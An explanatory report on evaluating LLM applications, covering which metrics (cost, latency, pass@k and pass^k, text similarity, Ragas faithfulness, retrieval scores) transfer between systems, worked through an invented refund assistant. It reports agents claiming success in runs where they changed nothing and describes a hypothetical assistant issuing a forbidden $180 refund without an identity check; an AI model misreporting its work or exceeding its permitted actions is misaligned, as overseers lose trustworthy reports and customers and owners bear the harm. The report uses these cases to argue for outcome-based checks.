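# Which Evaluation Metrics Transfer Across LLM Applications and Which Must Be Designed for Each System

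## What a metric consists of and what it means for it to transfer

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on a vast amount of text to continue any text it receives. Most people use one through an LLM application, which combines the model with prompts, documents, tools and ordinary code. Examples include customer-service bots, document search and coding assistants. An evaluation metric turns what an application does into a number or a verdict, such as the dollars spent per task or the share of answers that a reviewer accepts.

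A team that builds a second application can sometimes reuse the metrics from its first. Dollars per task, for example, means the same thing for a legal search tool as for a travel-booking agent. But the share of refunds that stayed within company rules applies only to companies that give refunds, and what it measures depends on each company's rules. Many metrics fall between these two, so a team can reuse some of their parts but has to rebuild others.

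### Applications, agents and the evidence a run leaves

Many applications use a company's documents to answer questions. The usual design is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which the system searches the documents for relevant passages and the model writes its answer from those passages.

An agent also takes actions. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* uses the word "agent" only for systems that carry out tasks independently on a user's behalf. It excludes simple chatbots and sentiment classifiers, because their models do not control the workflow. An agent's model acts by issuing a tool call, a request to run a named function with given arguments, such as refunding $40 on a particular order. The surrounding software, known as the harness, runs the function and returns the result, and the model then chooses its next step. Testing an agent therefore means testing the model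 and harness together, as Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out.

In an invented example, an online shop accepts unopened goods back within 30 days. Its support assistant answers customers' questions from the written returns policy, which makes it a RAG system, and can issue refunds, which also makes it an agent. It may refund up to $100 per order after checking the customer's identity, and must pass any larger refund to a human. An agent's policy is the set of such rules on what it may, must and must not do. A permitted action is a tool call that the policy allows in the circumstances, such as refunding $40 for an unopened item ten days after purchase, once the assistant has checked the customer's identity. Making the same call without the identity check is a violation. An omission can also be a violation, such as failing to pass a customer with a $180 claim to a human.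 OpenAI similarly lists large refunds and order cancellations among the actions that call for human oversight until there is some confidence in the agent.

A run of the assistant produces two kinds of evidence. The trace is the full record of the run, with its messages, tool calls, retrieved documents and results. The outcome is the state of the database, files or other environment when the run ends. What the agent reports in the trace can differ from the outcome. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent may end by saying it has booked the flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database.

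In *Beyond Leaderboards*, Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that handled events from office programs such as Jira and Outlook. Depending on the setup, the agent claimed success in 0% to 55% of the runs in which it had changed nothing. They therefore ranked a system's own report lowest on a five-step scale of evidence, below even a static check of its output.

### Three kinds of grader

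Whatever assigns the score is the grader, and it can be code, a language model or a person.

Code works well for grading conditions that can be written as a rule. For the support assistant, a short script can look up the refund record, compare the amount with $100 and confirm that an identity check came earlier in the trace. These graders are fast, cheap and reproducible, but they reject good answers in a form they weren't written to accept. Anthropic describes one that expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong.

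A judge is a language model used as a grader. It can decide whether an explanation was clear or a tone suitable, which simple rules can't capture. However, it costs more than code and may give different verdicts on the same text. It also needs to be checked against human labels to measure how many real failures it catches and how many good outputs it passes. People remain the reference for matters of judgement, but they are too expensive and slow to grade every run. Most evaluations of agents therefore combine code, judges and people. For the assistant, code might check the money, a judge might check the wording, and a returns specialist might check a sample of the judge's verdicts.

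### Benchmarks and product evaluations

A benchmark is a public set of tasks for comparing models or agents. A product evaluation tests whether a particular application does what its owner wants. hamel.dev's *AI Evals*, a Q&A collection from Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar's teaching, illustrates the difference with an agent that cancels orders. Its product evaluation might check that the agent picked the right order and waited for the cancellation tool to succeed before telling the customer the order was cancelled. A high score on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) or Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) gives little information about either, because those benchmarks have no access to the company's systems.

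The benchmarks don't include this company's order records, its cancellation function and the ways that function can fail, or its view of when a customer may hear good news. Telling the customer too early is a failure mode, meaning a specific, recurring way an application goes wrong, and it can occur only in a system that combines these parts. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares testing a language model to examining an engine, and testing an agent to assessing the whole car under various driving conditions.

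Companies that build the models make the same distinction. OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) separates "frontier evals", which its researchers use to measure models across domains, from "contextual evals" for a specific product or workflow, and reports that internal teams have written dozens of contextual evals. If a developer with full access to its own models still needs them, its customers almost certainly need them too. Benchmarks are still useful at the start of a project, when a team must choose a model. Rudd, Andrews and Tully (2025) write in *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* that benchmarks give quick first insights but often lack specificity for the use at hand and may overlap with the model's training data.

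### The four parts of a metric

Between a public benchmark and a test written from nothing lie the ready-made metrics that evaluation libraries ship, with names such as helpfulness, coherence or faithfulness. hamel.dev advises against them as measures of quality, on the ground that they waste time and create false confidence, and would keep them only for finding traces worth reading. As a warning against trusting a score by its name, this is sound. But it treats a metric as one block, to take or leave whole, and a metric has at least four parts:

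- the **definition**, which fixes the quantity;
- the **scoring procedure**, by which a grader gets from a trace or an outcome to a value;
- the **test cases**, meaning the inputs, with whatever documents, database records and expected results go with them;
- the **pass mark**, the value that the owner will accept.

Two metrics for the support assistant show how differently these parts travel.

| Part | Faithfulness of its answers | Refunds within policy |
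|---|---|---|
| Definition | Share of an answer's statements that the supplied documents support | Share of runs with no violation of the refund rules |
| Scoring procedure | A judge checks each statement against the retrieved policy text | Code checks amounts, identity checks and handovers |
| Test cases | Customers' questions about returns, with the shop's policy | Orders above and below $100, from customers who do and do not pass the identity check |
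| Pass mark | Perhaps 0.95 | Perhaps no violation in any run |

Another shop, or a bank, could reuse the definition of faithfulness word for word and try the same judge, but it would have to replace the questions and documents. It could reuse little from the refund column beyond the general form of the definition, because the script encodes this shop's limit and the cases test this shop's rules. Similarly, Mohammadi and colleagues note that a company's compliance tests may need private cases that reflect its actual policies.

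The division into four parts is a working device for this report, not a standard of the field. The most similar published framework comes from the social sciences. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, adapt it with four levels: a broad background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instruments that measure it, and the resulting measurements. Their second and third levels correspond roughly to definition and scoring procedure. Separating these lets people who can't debug a classifier still debate what it should detect. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) likewise puts an explicit account of the concept before any benchmark, classifier or judge. The social scientists' framework traditionally excludes the choice of test cases, and it doesn't include pass marks. Rudd and colleagues use a different division, into datasets, metrics and methodology.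 This report treats test cases and pass marks as separate parts because they are the least likely to transfer.

Faithfulness shows how far the parts can drift apart under a single name. Suppose the assistant writes that customers may return unopened goods within 30 days and that the shop pays the postage, while the policy is silent on postage. Haystack, a toolkit for building RAG systems, counts the statements that a judge can infer from the documents, so one statement of the two passes. By the rule in DeepEval's *Faithfulness*, the documentation of an evaluation library, a claim is truthful if it contradicts nothing in the documents, and both pass. (The same documentation says further down that a claim missing from the retrieved text counts as unfaithful, so users had better test which reading their judge follows.)

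Scales and pass marks differ as well. DeepEval scores from 0 to 1 with a default pass mark of 0.5, so an answer passes even if half of its claims contradict the policy. Microsoft's *Retrieval-Augmented 世代(RAG)評估器*, a guide to the company's own evaluators, describes one that scores what it calls groundedness from 1 to 5 with a default pass mark of 3, and a stricter version that returns only true or false. None of these defaults reflects how much a wrong answer about returns costs a shop.

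Even a team with a single purpose needs different pass marks for different tests. Anthropic says that tests of new capabilities should start at a low pass rate, to leave room for improvement, and that tests guarding existing behaviour should stay near 100%. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) proposes a minimum set of evaluation materials for LLM applications and offers its numerical thresholds only as starting points, to be adjusted for risk, traffic and the failures seen in use.

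With test cases, the arithmetic travels and the content does not. Rudd and colleagues give the standard estimate of how many cases a test needs:

n = z² × m(1 − m) / ε²

Here m is the expected score, ε is the margin of error, and z is a constant for the chosen confidence level (1.96 for 95%). An expected score of 80% with a margin of five percentage points requires about 246 cases in any application, but the choice of cases depends on the shop's customers.

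Errors in the scoring procedure or the cases can affect a score more than anything else. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark that asks agents to reproduce published research, Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 first scored 42%. A researcher then found overly strict number matching, ambiguous task descriptions and tasks that nobody could reproduce exactly. Anthropic reports that the model scored 95% after these problems were fixed and it was run in a less restrictive harness. The model and the ability the benchmark was meant to measure were the same both times.

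### What counts as transfer

A part of a metric transfers if a second application can use it unchanged and it still measures what it measured in the first. The second condition is harder to meet. A judge's prompt is easy to copy, but evidence that the judge agrees with human experts in one application does not establish that it will in another. Wallach and colleagues hold that an instrument with good evidence of validity in one context may fail in another, so its validity should be examined again in each new context.

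Comparing the scores themselves requires more. Grynets and colleagues allow two values to be compared only if they measure the same attribute, come from the same dataset and share an evaluation context, which includes the scoring protocol and the versions of the evaluation software. Scores from before and after a metric library update are therefore not comparable. Under this rule, faithfulness scores of 0.92 at the shop and 0.88 at a bank do not show that the shop has the better system, because the questions and documents differ. The rule is strict and will frustrate a manager who wants one dashboard for ten products, but without it, differences between test sets would be mistaken for differences between products.

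A finding does not necessarily transfer just because the metric behind it does. Grynets and colleagues rewrote the instructions for a system that sorts users' requests by intent, then measured accuracy, the share of requests sorted correctly, on three deployments. The rewrite raised accuracy by 4.6 percentage points on one deployment, lowered it by 3.4 on another and did not change it on the third, so advice to use the new wording would not apply to all three even though the metric did.

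### Why a score for answers is silent about refunds

Suppose a customer asks the support assistant about returning unopened headphones that cost $180. The assistant states the 30-day rule correctly, refunds the full $180 without an identity check, and reports the refund. This breaks the policy twice, because the assistant skipped the identity check and refunded an amount it should have passed to a human. Its answer is still entirely faithful, since the policy text supports what it said about the 30 days and the refund tool's reply supports what it said about the money. Letting the judge see the tool results does not expose the violations. Microsoft's groundedness evaluator can use those results when it grades an agent, but it checks whether the answer matches them, and an honest report of a forbidden refund does.

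Now suppose the assistant tells another customer that the return period is 60 days, then checks the customer's identity and refunds $40 for an unopened item bought last week. The faithfulness score drops even though the refund is correct. Faithfulness therefore ranks this run, which has no violations, below the run with two.

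## Cost, speed, repeated-run reliability and text similarity

A team can measure the support assistant's speed, cost, technical failures and token use without reading the returns policy. Tokens are the fragments of words in which models read and write text, and providers charge by the token. Anthropic notes that a team gets these figures without extra work once it has a fixed set of test tasks. The same definitions apply to any application, but two systems' figures are comparable only if both teams counted the same things and ran the same work under the same conditions.

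### Latency and error rate

Latency, or waiting time, can be measured at several points in a single request. *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology*, published by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, defines three measures. Time to first token runs from sending the request to receiving the first token. Time to first answer token also includes the time a reasoning model spends working through a problem before answering. End-to-end time runs until the last token arrives. A reasoning model can therefore score well on time to first token and still keep a customer waiting for the answer.

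For tasks with several turns, Artificial Analysis excludes the time tools take to run between requests. This is fair when comparing companies that host models, but if the shop's refund function takes eight seconds, the customer waits eight seconds longer. A product team should therefore measure the customer's full wait, including tool time.

Test conditions affect speed figures as much as the definition does. In each run, Artificial Analysis sends the same prompts to every provider under concurrent load. It tests from one data-centre region in the United States, which it admits may favour some providers. It also varies the prompts, because output speed depends on the type of text a model writes. Figures from a single tester can stop being comparable over time. Until November 2026, Artificial Analysis measured output speed only after the first token. It now measures speed over the full request,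 including the initial wait, so a provider's published speed could fall without any change in its service.

Artificial Analysis defines the error rate as the share of requests that fail on the provider's side, through timeouts, rate limits or server faults. It excludes invalid requests and safety blocks. A session of several turns counts as one request and fails if any part of it fails, so longer sessions are more likely to fail. If each request has an independent 1% chance of failing, a ten-request session fails about 9.6% of the time. The error rate doesn't measure the quality of the work, so a forbidden $180 refund that goes through without a provider failure doesn't count as an error.

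### Tokens and cost

Token counts are a poor unit for comparing models because different models split the same text differently, as Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking Methodology* explains. The harness also affects cost. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that the cost of a completed software feature varied about 2.5-fold between harnesses running the same model.

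Token use also varies from run to run. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times on each of 500 real software problems. On average, the most expensive run of a problem cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases token use differed 30-fold. A budget based on one run per task is therefore unreliable.

To turn tokens into money, a team needs to know which kind of token it is paying for. An agent resends the whole conversation at every step, and providers store the unchanged beginning in a cache and charge less for rereading it. Weinberger and Hozez (2026), in *Token Reduction Is Not Cost Reduction*, reconstruct the bill of a coding agent this way:

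cost = P_in × (U + 1.25W + 0.1R) + P_out × O

P_in and P_out are the prices per input and output token. U is the number of uncached input tokens, W the number written to the cache, R the number read from it, and O the number of output tokens. The multipliers 1.25 and 0.1 are specific to the tested provider and cache setting, so another team must substitute its own.

Suppose a refund conversation uses 2,000 uncached input tokens, 10,000 cache writes, 40,000 cache reads and 1,000 output tokens. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, it costs about 7 cents with cache pricing, but 17 cents if all the input is charged at the full price. The gap can be much wider. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026) describes a deployment in which 99.3% of input tokens were cache reads and caching cut the cost by 88.6%.

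Caching also explains why using fewer tokens can cost more. The most aggressive compression that Weinberger and Hozez tested removed 38.4% of the tokens in tool outputs, but the bill rose by 6.8%. Tool outputs had made up only about 3% of the cost, and compression can lead an agent to take extra turns looking for the information it removed. *Context Has a Price* (2026) points out that editing an earlier part of a prompt also invalidates the cache for everything after the edit, so the provider charges full price for that text again.

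Listed prices are also an unreliable guide to what a model will cost to run. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine tasks and found that the model with the lower listed price cost more in 21.8% of pairings. Moon (2026) reports in *The Price of Thinking* that a later version of the study puts the share at roughly one in three. Prompt length can also change which model costs less, because OpenAI doubles its input price for requests above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic does not, according to Epoch AI.

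A published cost per task is usable only if it states the date of the prices, the settings, how caching was treated and what the cost covers. For example, *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) calculates cost by charging all input at the full rate, and it leaves out the cost of the models that play the customer and grade the replies. This treats the thirteen systems with listed token prices the same way, but the results would not predict what a user would be billed.

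Cost per task also ignores whether the task succeeded. Weinberger and Hozez divide the cost of all runs, including failures, by the number of successes. Moon does the same for 30 competition mathematics problems. GPT-5.6 Terra solved 28 at 2.5 cents per correct answer, and Claude Fable 5 solved all 30 at 21.6 cents. Terra looks almost nine times better value, but only if a wrong answer costs nothing beyond its tokens. On these figures, each error avoided by choosing Fable costs about $2.90, which is cheap if the error is a mistaken $180 refund. (Two problems out of 30 could easily be luck, so the calculation is more instructive than the result.)

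### Repeated runs: pass@k and pass^k

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran twelve configurations of coding agents ten times each on 500 tasks. Each configuration's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points across its runs. Setting the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next token, to zero did not remove the variation. An improvement of two or three points between single runs may therefore be noise.

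Two metrics describe repeated attempts. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced pass^k for customer-service agents. If an agent succeeds at a task with probability p, and its attempts are independent, then:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

Nobody knows p, so a team runs each task n times, counts c successes, and estimates both metrics from the counts:

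pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. Suppose the assistant handles one refund request correctly in four runs out of five. There are ten possible sets of three runs, and four of them contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 for this task is 4/10, or 40%.

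A simpler-looking shortcut, cubing the observed success rate, gives 51%. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain that this shortcut is too high on average because it can in effect count the same successful run more than once, as if it were a new attempt. For a task with a true success rate of 80%, the correct pass^3 is 51.2%. Over many sets of five runs, the estimator above would average that value, while the shortcut would average 58.5%.

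The order of the calculation matters too. A team must compute pass^k for each task and then average, because two agents with the same mean success rate can differ widely in consistency:

| Success rate on the tasks | Mean | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% on every task | 75% | 98% | 42% |
| 100% on half, 50% on the other half | 75% | 94% | 56% |

In the top row, pass^3 is 0.75³, or 42%. In the bottom row, half the tasks contribute 1 and the other half 0.5³ = 0.125, which averages to 56%. The agent in the bottom row is also easier to use, because its owner can give it the tasks it never fails and send the rest to people.

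Real agents differ from the uniform case even more. One coding agent that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had a mean success rate of 34.4%. If it had succeeded at that rate on every task, its pass^5 would have been about 0.5% and its pass@5 about 88%. The measured values were 15.5% and 52.9%, so it must have succeeded often on some tasks and almost never on others. On CRM-Agent-Bench, the leading system averaged 85.53% over three runs and succeeded in all three on 78.20% of tasks, compared with the roughly 63% that a uniform rate would imply.

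*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) shows that a hidden condition shared by several attempts, such as the state of a cache, also raises pass^k and lowers pass@k relative to independent attempts with the same mean success rate. An agent may therefore look more consistent in three runs made within a minute of each other than it will be over a month.

More runs cannot make up for too few tasks. With M tasks and n runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu give the variance of the mean success rate as:

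variance = A/M + B/(nM)

A is the variance in true success rates across tasks, and B is the average of p(1 − p), the randomness within a task. Running each task more times shrinks only the term containing B. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, the correct standard error was 7.3 percentage points. Treating the 400 runs as separate tasks gave 2.5 points, an underestimate that could make a chance difference look like progress.

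All these formulas transfer because they use only passes and failures as input, but each application must define what counts as a pass. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-stage analysis, pass^3 requires every decision to be correct on all three attempts. *Claw-Eval* (2026) scores each run and counts 0.75 or more as a pass. Moving that threshold to anywhere between 0.70 and 0.80 barely changed the ranking of models by pass^3, but at 0.90 the rank correlation with the original order fell to 0.74 (1 means the same order).

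Suppose the support assistant issues the right refund in 95% of runs of every task, but in only 85% does it also check the customer's identity first. For these same runs, pass^3 is 86% if success requires only the right refund and 61% if it also requires the identity check. Two companies' pass^3 scores may therefore measure different things, depending on how each company defines success.

The choice between the metrics depends on what happens to failed attempts. Anthropic recommends pass@k for tools where one success is enough, and pass^k where users expect consistent behaviour. A coding tool can try five solutions, run the tests and keep one that works. But pass@k describes what users get only if the product can recognise the good attempt and the bad ones do no harm. Refunds meet neither condition, because the assistant may have no way to tell that it broke the policy, and a second attempt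 does not recover money already paid out. The shop should use pass^k, where k is the number of customers who make the same request.

The choice can determine whether a change looks worthwhile. Milletarì and Kundu compared a model before and after further training on business tasks. Its success rate on single attempts rose in all five business areas, but the difference in pass@5 was no longer statistically significant, and pass@20 was almost the same. The training seems mainly to have made the model more dependable on tasks it could already sometimes do. This helps a shop whose system gets one attempt at each task, but it adds almost nothing to a product that can make twenty.

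### BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore

Text-similarity metrics also run on any application without adjustment. They compare the system's text with a reference text, usually one that a person wrote. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the main ones. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, measures how many of the output's short word sequences also occur in the reference, and penalizes outputs that are too short. ROUGE, a standard metric for summaries, has several versions. ROUGE-1 counts shared words, ROUGE-2 counts shared word pairs, and ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. BERTScore compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent words in their context, so a synonym can count as a near match.

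In translation and summarising, a good output has to stay close to a known text, so overlap with that text is some evidence of quality. Even so, Yan (2024) notes in *Task-Specific LLM Evals that Do & Don't Work* that BLEU ranked last among the metrics compared at the main machine-translation workshop in 2022 and 2023. Yan also found that overlap scores for good and bad summaries were too close to set a useful pass mark, and that each new task needed its own reference texts.

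In most other applications, one wrong detail can outweigh everything else. hamel.dev's *Are similarity metrics (BERTScore, ROUGE, etc.) useful for evaluating LLM outputs?* (2025) gives the example of an estate agent's assistant that suggests viewings which aren't available. Suppose the reference reply is "You can view the flat on Maple Street on Tuesday at 3 pm", and the assistant writes the same sentence but with "Thursday", when the flat isn't available. Twelve of its 13 words match the reference. The correct reply "Tuesday at three works for Maple Street" matches on only four of its seven words. BERTScore would probably rate "three" and "3" as similar, but it may rate "Thursday" and "Tuesday" as almost as similar, since the two words appear in similar contexts. A few lines of code that check the calendar would catch the error every time.

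Text-similarity scores can be poor measures of answer quality. In *Pass or Fail?* (2026), a study of Greek school examinations, BERTScore gave 0.70 to a completely wrong mathematics answer that a judge scored at 0. BERTScore's averages for different models all fell between 64% and 71%, while the judge's ranged from about 31% for a weak model to 84% for a strong one. *BALSAM* (2025) found that BLEU and ROUGE correlated very poorly with human ratings of Arabic outputs, partly because Arabic words change form so much that exact matches are rare. BERTScore did better, but its average correlation was still low. For factual question answering, *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that ROUGE passed wrong answers and failed right ones across every dataset and model tested.

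Text similarity metrics can be defined and scored the same way in a new application and still not transfer, because closeness to a reference no longer indicates a good answer.

Similarity remains useful when the goal is to measure closeness itself. A search system can rank passages by how close their embeddings are to the question's embedding. hamel.dev also suggests average pairwise similarity as a measure of variety. A team that wants five different advertising slogans can average the similarity of all ten pairs, and a lower average indicates more varied slogans. This needs no reference text, but it does not measure whether any of the slogans is good.

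## How faithfulness and retrieval quality are scored

RAG systems can often be scored without the reference answers that text-similarity metrics need, because each run provides three texts to compare: the user's question, the retrieved context (the passages that the search fetched) and the answer. hamel.dev lists three relations among them, based on a scheme by Jason Liu: whether the context is relevant to the question, whether the answer is faithful to the context, and whether the answer addresses the question. These relations apply whatever the documents are about, so the shop and a bank can share the definitions.

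In *Ragas*, Es, James and colleagues (2023) turned the three relations into formulas that a language model can compute without reference answers, and they released the formulas as a software library of the same name. The definition of faithfulness has since spread well beyond the library. For example, the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* lists the same formula.

### Faithfulness, step by step

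The judge works in two steps. It first receives the question and the answer, and breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more short statements. It then receives those statements together with the context. For each statement it writes a brief explanation, followed by a yes or no on whether the context supports it. The score is:

F = |V| / |S|

|S| is the number of statements and |V| is the number that the judge found supported.

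Suppose a customer asks the support assistant, "Can I return unopened headphones, and when will I get my money?" The search fetches the part of the policy with the 30-day rule and the identity check. The assistant replies: "You can return unopened headphones within 30 days. We'll check your identity before we issue the refund, and the money will arrive within five working days."

| Statement | Does the context support it? |
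|---|---|
| Customers can return unopened headphones within 30 days | Yes |
| The shop checks the customer's identity before a refund | Yes |
| The money arrives within five working days | No, the policy gives no time |

Two of the three statements have support, so F = 2/3, or 0.67.

That figure depends on how the judge splits the answer into statements. If it keeps the assistant's second sentence whole, the sentence fails because of the five days, and F drops to 1/2. If it splits the first sentence into three statements (headphones are returnable, they must be unopened, the limit is 30 days), four of five pass and F rises to 0.80. Ragas' *Factual Correctness*, the guide to a related metric, describes one setting for how finely the judge divides a sentence and another for how much of its detail the judge keeps. A judge that kept only the main points might drop the five working days and score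 the answer 1. In *Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain*, Roychowdhury, Soman and colleagues (2024) found that the judge sometimes split a simple statement into several sentences and left a complex one partly intact.

The formula also gives every statement the same weight. An answer with 20 statements, 19 of them supported, scores 0.95 even if the unsupported one is a made-up $500 refund limit. A shop with a pass mark of 0.95 would accept it. For serious errors, the number of unsupported statements is therefore more useful than their share.

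### Answer relevance and context relevance

To score answer relevance, Ragas works backwards. A language model reads the answer and writes n questions that it might be answering. The software then compares each of them with the user's real question:

AR = (1/n) × [sim(q, q₁) + … + sim(q, qₙ)]

Here q is the real question, q₁ to qₙ are the generated ones, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings, which is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction. If the assistant had told the customer only about the 30 days, all the generated questions would be about the return period and none about the money. If their similarities to the real question were 0.80, 0.75 and 0.70, the score would be their average, 0.75.

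The metric doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Changing "30 days" to "60 days" would leave the generated questions, and so the score, almost unchanged. Even a perfect answer can score below 1. In Ragas' *Response Relevancy*, a correct and complete reply about the date of the first Super Bowl scores 0.92.

Answer relevance scores also depend on the embedding model. Roychowdhury and colleagues found that, when the search had retrieved the right section of the telecom standards, answer relevance averaged 0.90 with one embedding model and 0.55 with another, while faithfulness averaged 0.91 with both. A team therefore has to set a new pass mark for answer relevance whenever it changes its embedding model, even within one application.

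Context relevance is meant to penalise padding. Es and colleagues give two reasons to care about it: long contexts cost money, and models often overlook information in the middle of them. In the 2023 version, the judge copies out the sentences that could help answer the question, without changing them, and the score is:

CR = sentences copied out / all sentences in the context

If the search fetches a ten-sentence passage and two of the sentences are useful, CR is 0.2. If the shop splits its policy into five-sentence passages and the two useful sentences fall in the same one, CR doubles to 0.4, although the assistant has the same useful information. In the telecom study, average CR was only 0.29 when the search had found the right section and 0.16 when it had not. Roychowdhury and colleagues concluded that CR was hard to interpret, partly because it depends so much on passage length.

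### Faithful answers that are wrong

Suppose the shop shortened its return period from 60 days to 30 last spring but left the old policy in the collection. A customer asks how long they have to return a kettle. The search fetches the old policy, and the assistant answers "60 days". The context supports the only statement in the answer, so F = 1. The answer addresses the question, and the passage is on the right subject. All three metrics can be high even though the answer is wrong and a customer who tries to return the kettle on day 45 will be refused.

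No improvement in the judge would fix this, because the current rule appears in none of the three texts. Faithfulness measures agreement with the documents supplied, and correctness measures agreement with the facts. To measure correctness, a team needs a fourth text: a reference answer from someone who knows the current policy. Ragas' factual correctness metric splits both the answer and the reference into claims and counts three things:

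- true positives (TP), the claims in the answer that the reference also contains;
- false positives (FP), the claims in the answer that the reference lacks;
- false negatives (FN), the claims in the reference that the answer lacks.

Precision is TP/(TP + FP), recall is TP/(TP + FN), and the default score, F1, is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In the kettle example, the reference is "30 days" and the answer is "60 days", so there are no true positives and the answer scores 0 for correctness, although it scores 1 for faithfulness.

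The same value also means different things on the two scores. In Ragas' example, the answer places the Eiffel Tower in Paris, and the reference also gives its height. The answer is correct but incomplete, so precision is 1, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. The headphones answer's faithfulness score was also 0.67, but because it included a promise that isn't in the policy.

The telecom study shows how much the scores can differ. Roychowdhury and colleagues gave a model only the top search result for each of 715 questions, and in one configuration that result was the wrong section for 213 of them.

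| Search result | Average faithfulness | Average factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Right section (502 questions) | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| Wrong section (213 questions) | 0.71 | 0.24 |

A team that watched only faithfulness would have seen a moderate drop where correctness collapsed.

An answer can also be correct without being faithful, if the fact comes from the model's training and is missing from the context. When Roychowdhury and colleagues fine-tuned the model, its correctness on questions with the wrong section rose from 0.24 to 0.36, and its faithfulness fell from 0.71 to 0.58. They think the model was relying more on its training, and they would have preferred it not to answer at all. Whether the change is an improvement depends on the product. It might be for a quiz app, but a legal search tool has to show a source for its answers, so a correct answer without support is still a fault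 there.

### The 2023 validation

Es and colleagues tested their formulas on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after their model's training data ended. ChatGPT wrote a question about each page's introduction and answered it from that text. For each metric, the researchers then made a worse alternative, and two human annotators chose the better version. The researchers used gpt-3.5-turbo-16k for scoring, and a metric agreed with the annotators if it gave a higher score to the version they had chosen.

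| Metric | The worse alternative | Agreement with annotators | Agreement when ChatGPT simply gave a score from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | An answer written without the page | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Answer relevance | A deliberately incomplete answer | 0.78 | 0.52 |
| Context relevance | The same text padded with related but less relevant sentences | 0.70 | 0.63 |

The annotators agreed with each other in about 95% of cases on faithfulness and context relevance, and about 90% on answer relevance. The comparison with a plain score from 0 to 10 is the most useful result here, since it suggests that checking statements one by one helped the judge. (Part of the gap may come from ties, which the researchers broke at random for the plain score.)

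An agreement of 0.95 is impressive for its time, since guessing would give 0.5. But a pairwise test shows only that the metric can rank two answers. A metric that gave every good answer 0.55 and every bad one 0.50 would match the annotators' rankings every time, yet a pass mark of 0.95 would reject all of the answers. The shop grades answers one at a time, so it needs to know how many bad answers pass and how many good ones fail, which the test didn't measure.

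The paired answers were also easy to tell apart, at least for faithfulness. A model asked about an event after its training ended, without having seen the page, would probably get several things wrong. The support assistant is more likely to get one number wrong in an otherwise correct answer. Es and colleagues attribute the lower figure for answer relevance largely to the subtle differences between the two answers. The faithfulness figure might also have been lower if the pairs had differed by a single detail.

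Finally, the sample had only 50 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval around 0.70 runs from about 0.57 to 0.83. *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (Malin, Kalganova and Boulgouris, 2025) found across later work that language-model judges were commonly the metric closest to human judgement. That is a good reason to prefer them to word overlap, but even the best available metric may be too inaccurate for deciding whether a single answer passes.

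### Recall@k, precision@k and mean reciprocal rank

Since a wrong passage can ruin an answer without ruining its faithfulness score, retrieval needs tests of its own. hamel.dev recommends debugging it first, with the standard metrics of search engines. For a question with known relevant passages, and a search that returns a ranked list:

recall@k = relevant passages in the first k results / all relevant passages in the collection

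precision@k = relevant passages in the first k results / k

reciprocal rank = 1 / position of the first relevant passage

Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) is the average of the last quantity over all test questions. Suppose the shop tests three questions with k = 3:

| Question | Relevant passages | Their positions in the results | Recall@3 | Precision@3 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can I return unopened headphones? | 2 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 0.67 | 1 |
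| Who pays the postage? | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Who approves a $180 refund? | 2 | 4 and 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | **0.67** | **0.33** | **0.58** |

If the assistant receives only the first three passages, it gets nothing relevant to the third question, so recall@3 is zero. The question still scores above zero on MRR because a relevant passage appears in fourth place. MRR suits a search page where a person scans down the list until they find something useful. For a RAG system, recall at the number of passages the model receives is usually the better guide, particularly if an answer has to combine several rules.

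The highest possible Precision@3 score depends on the documents. Only one passage in the shop's collection deals with postage, so the postage question can't score above 0.33 however good the search is. An average of 0.33 may therefore be the best possible result in one application and a poor one in another.

Raising k, the number of passages retrieved, usually improves recall but uses more tokens. With one embedding model in the telecom study, the right section ranked first for 69% of questions, in the top three for 82%, and in the top five for 85%. Going from three to five passages added about three percentage points, and a team would have to decide whether that gain justifies the longer prompts.

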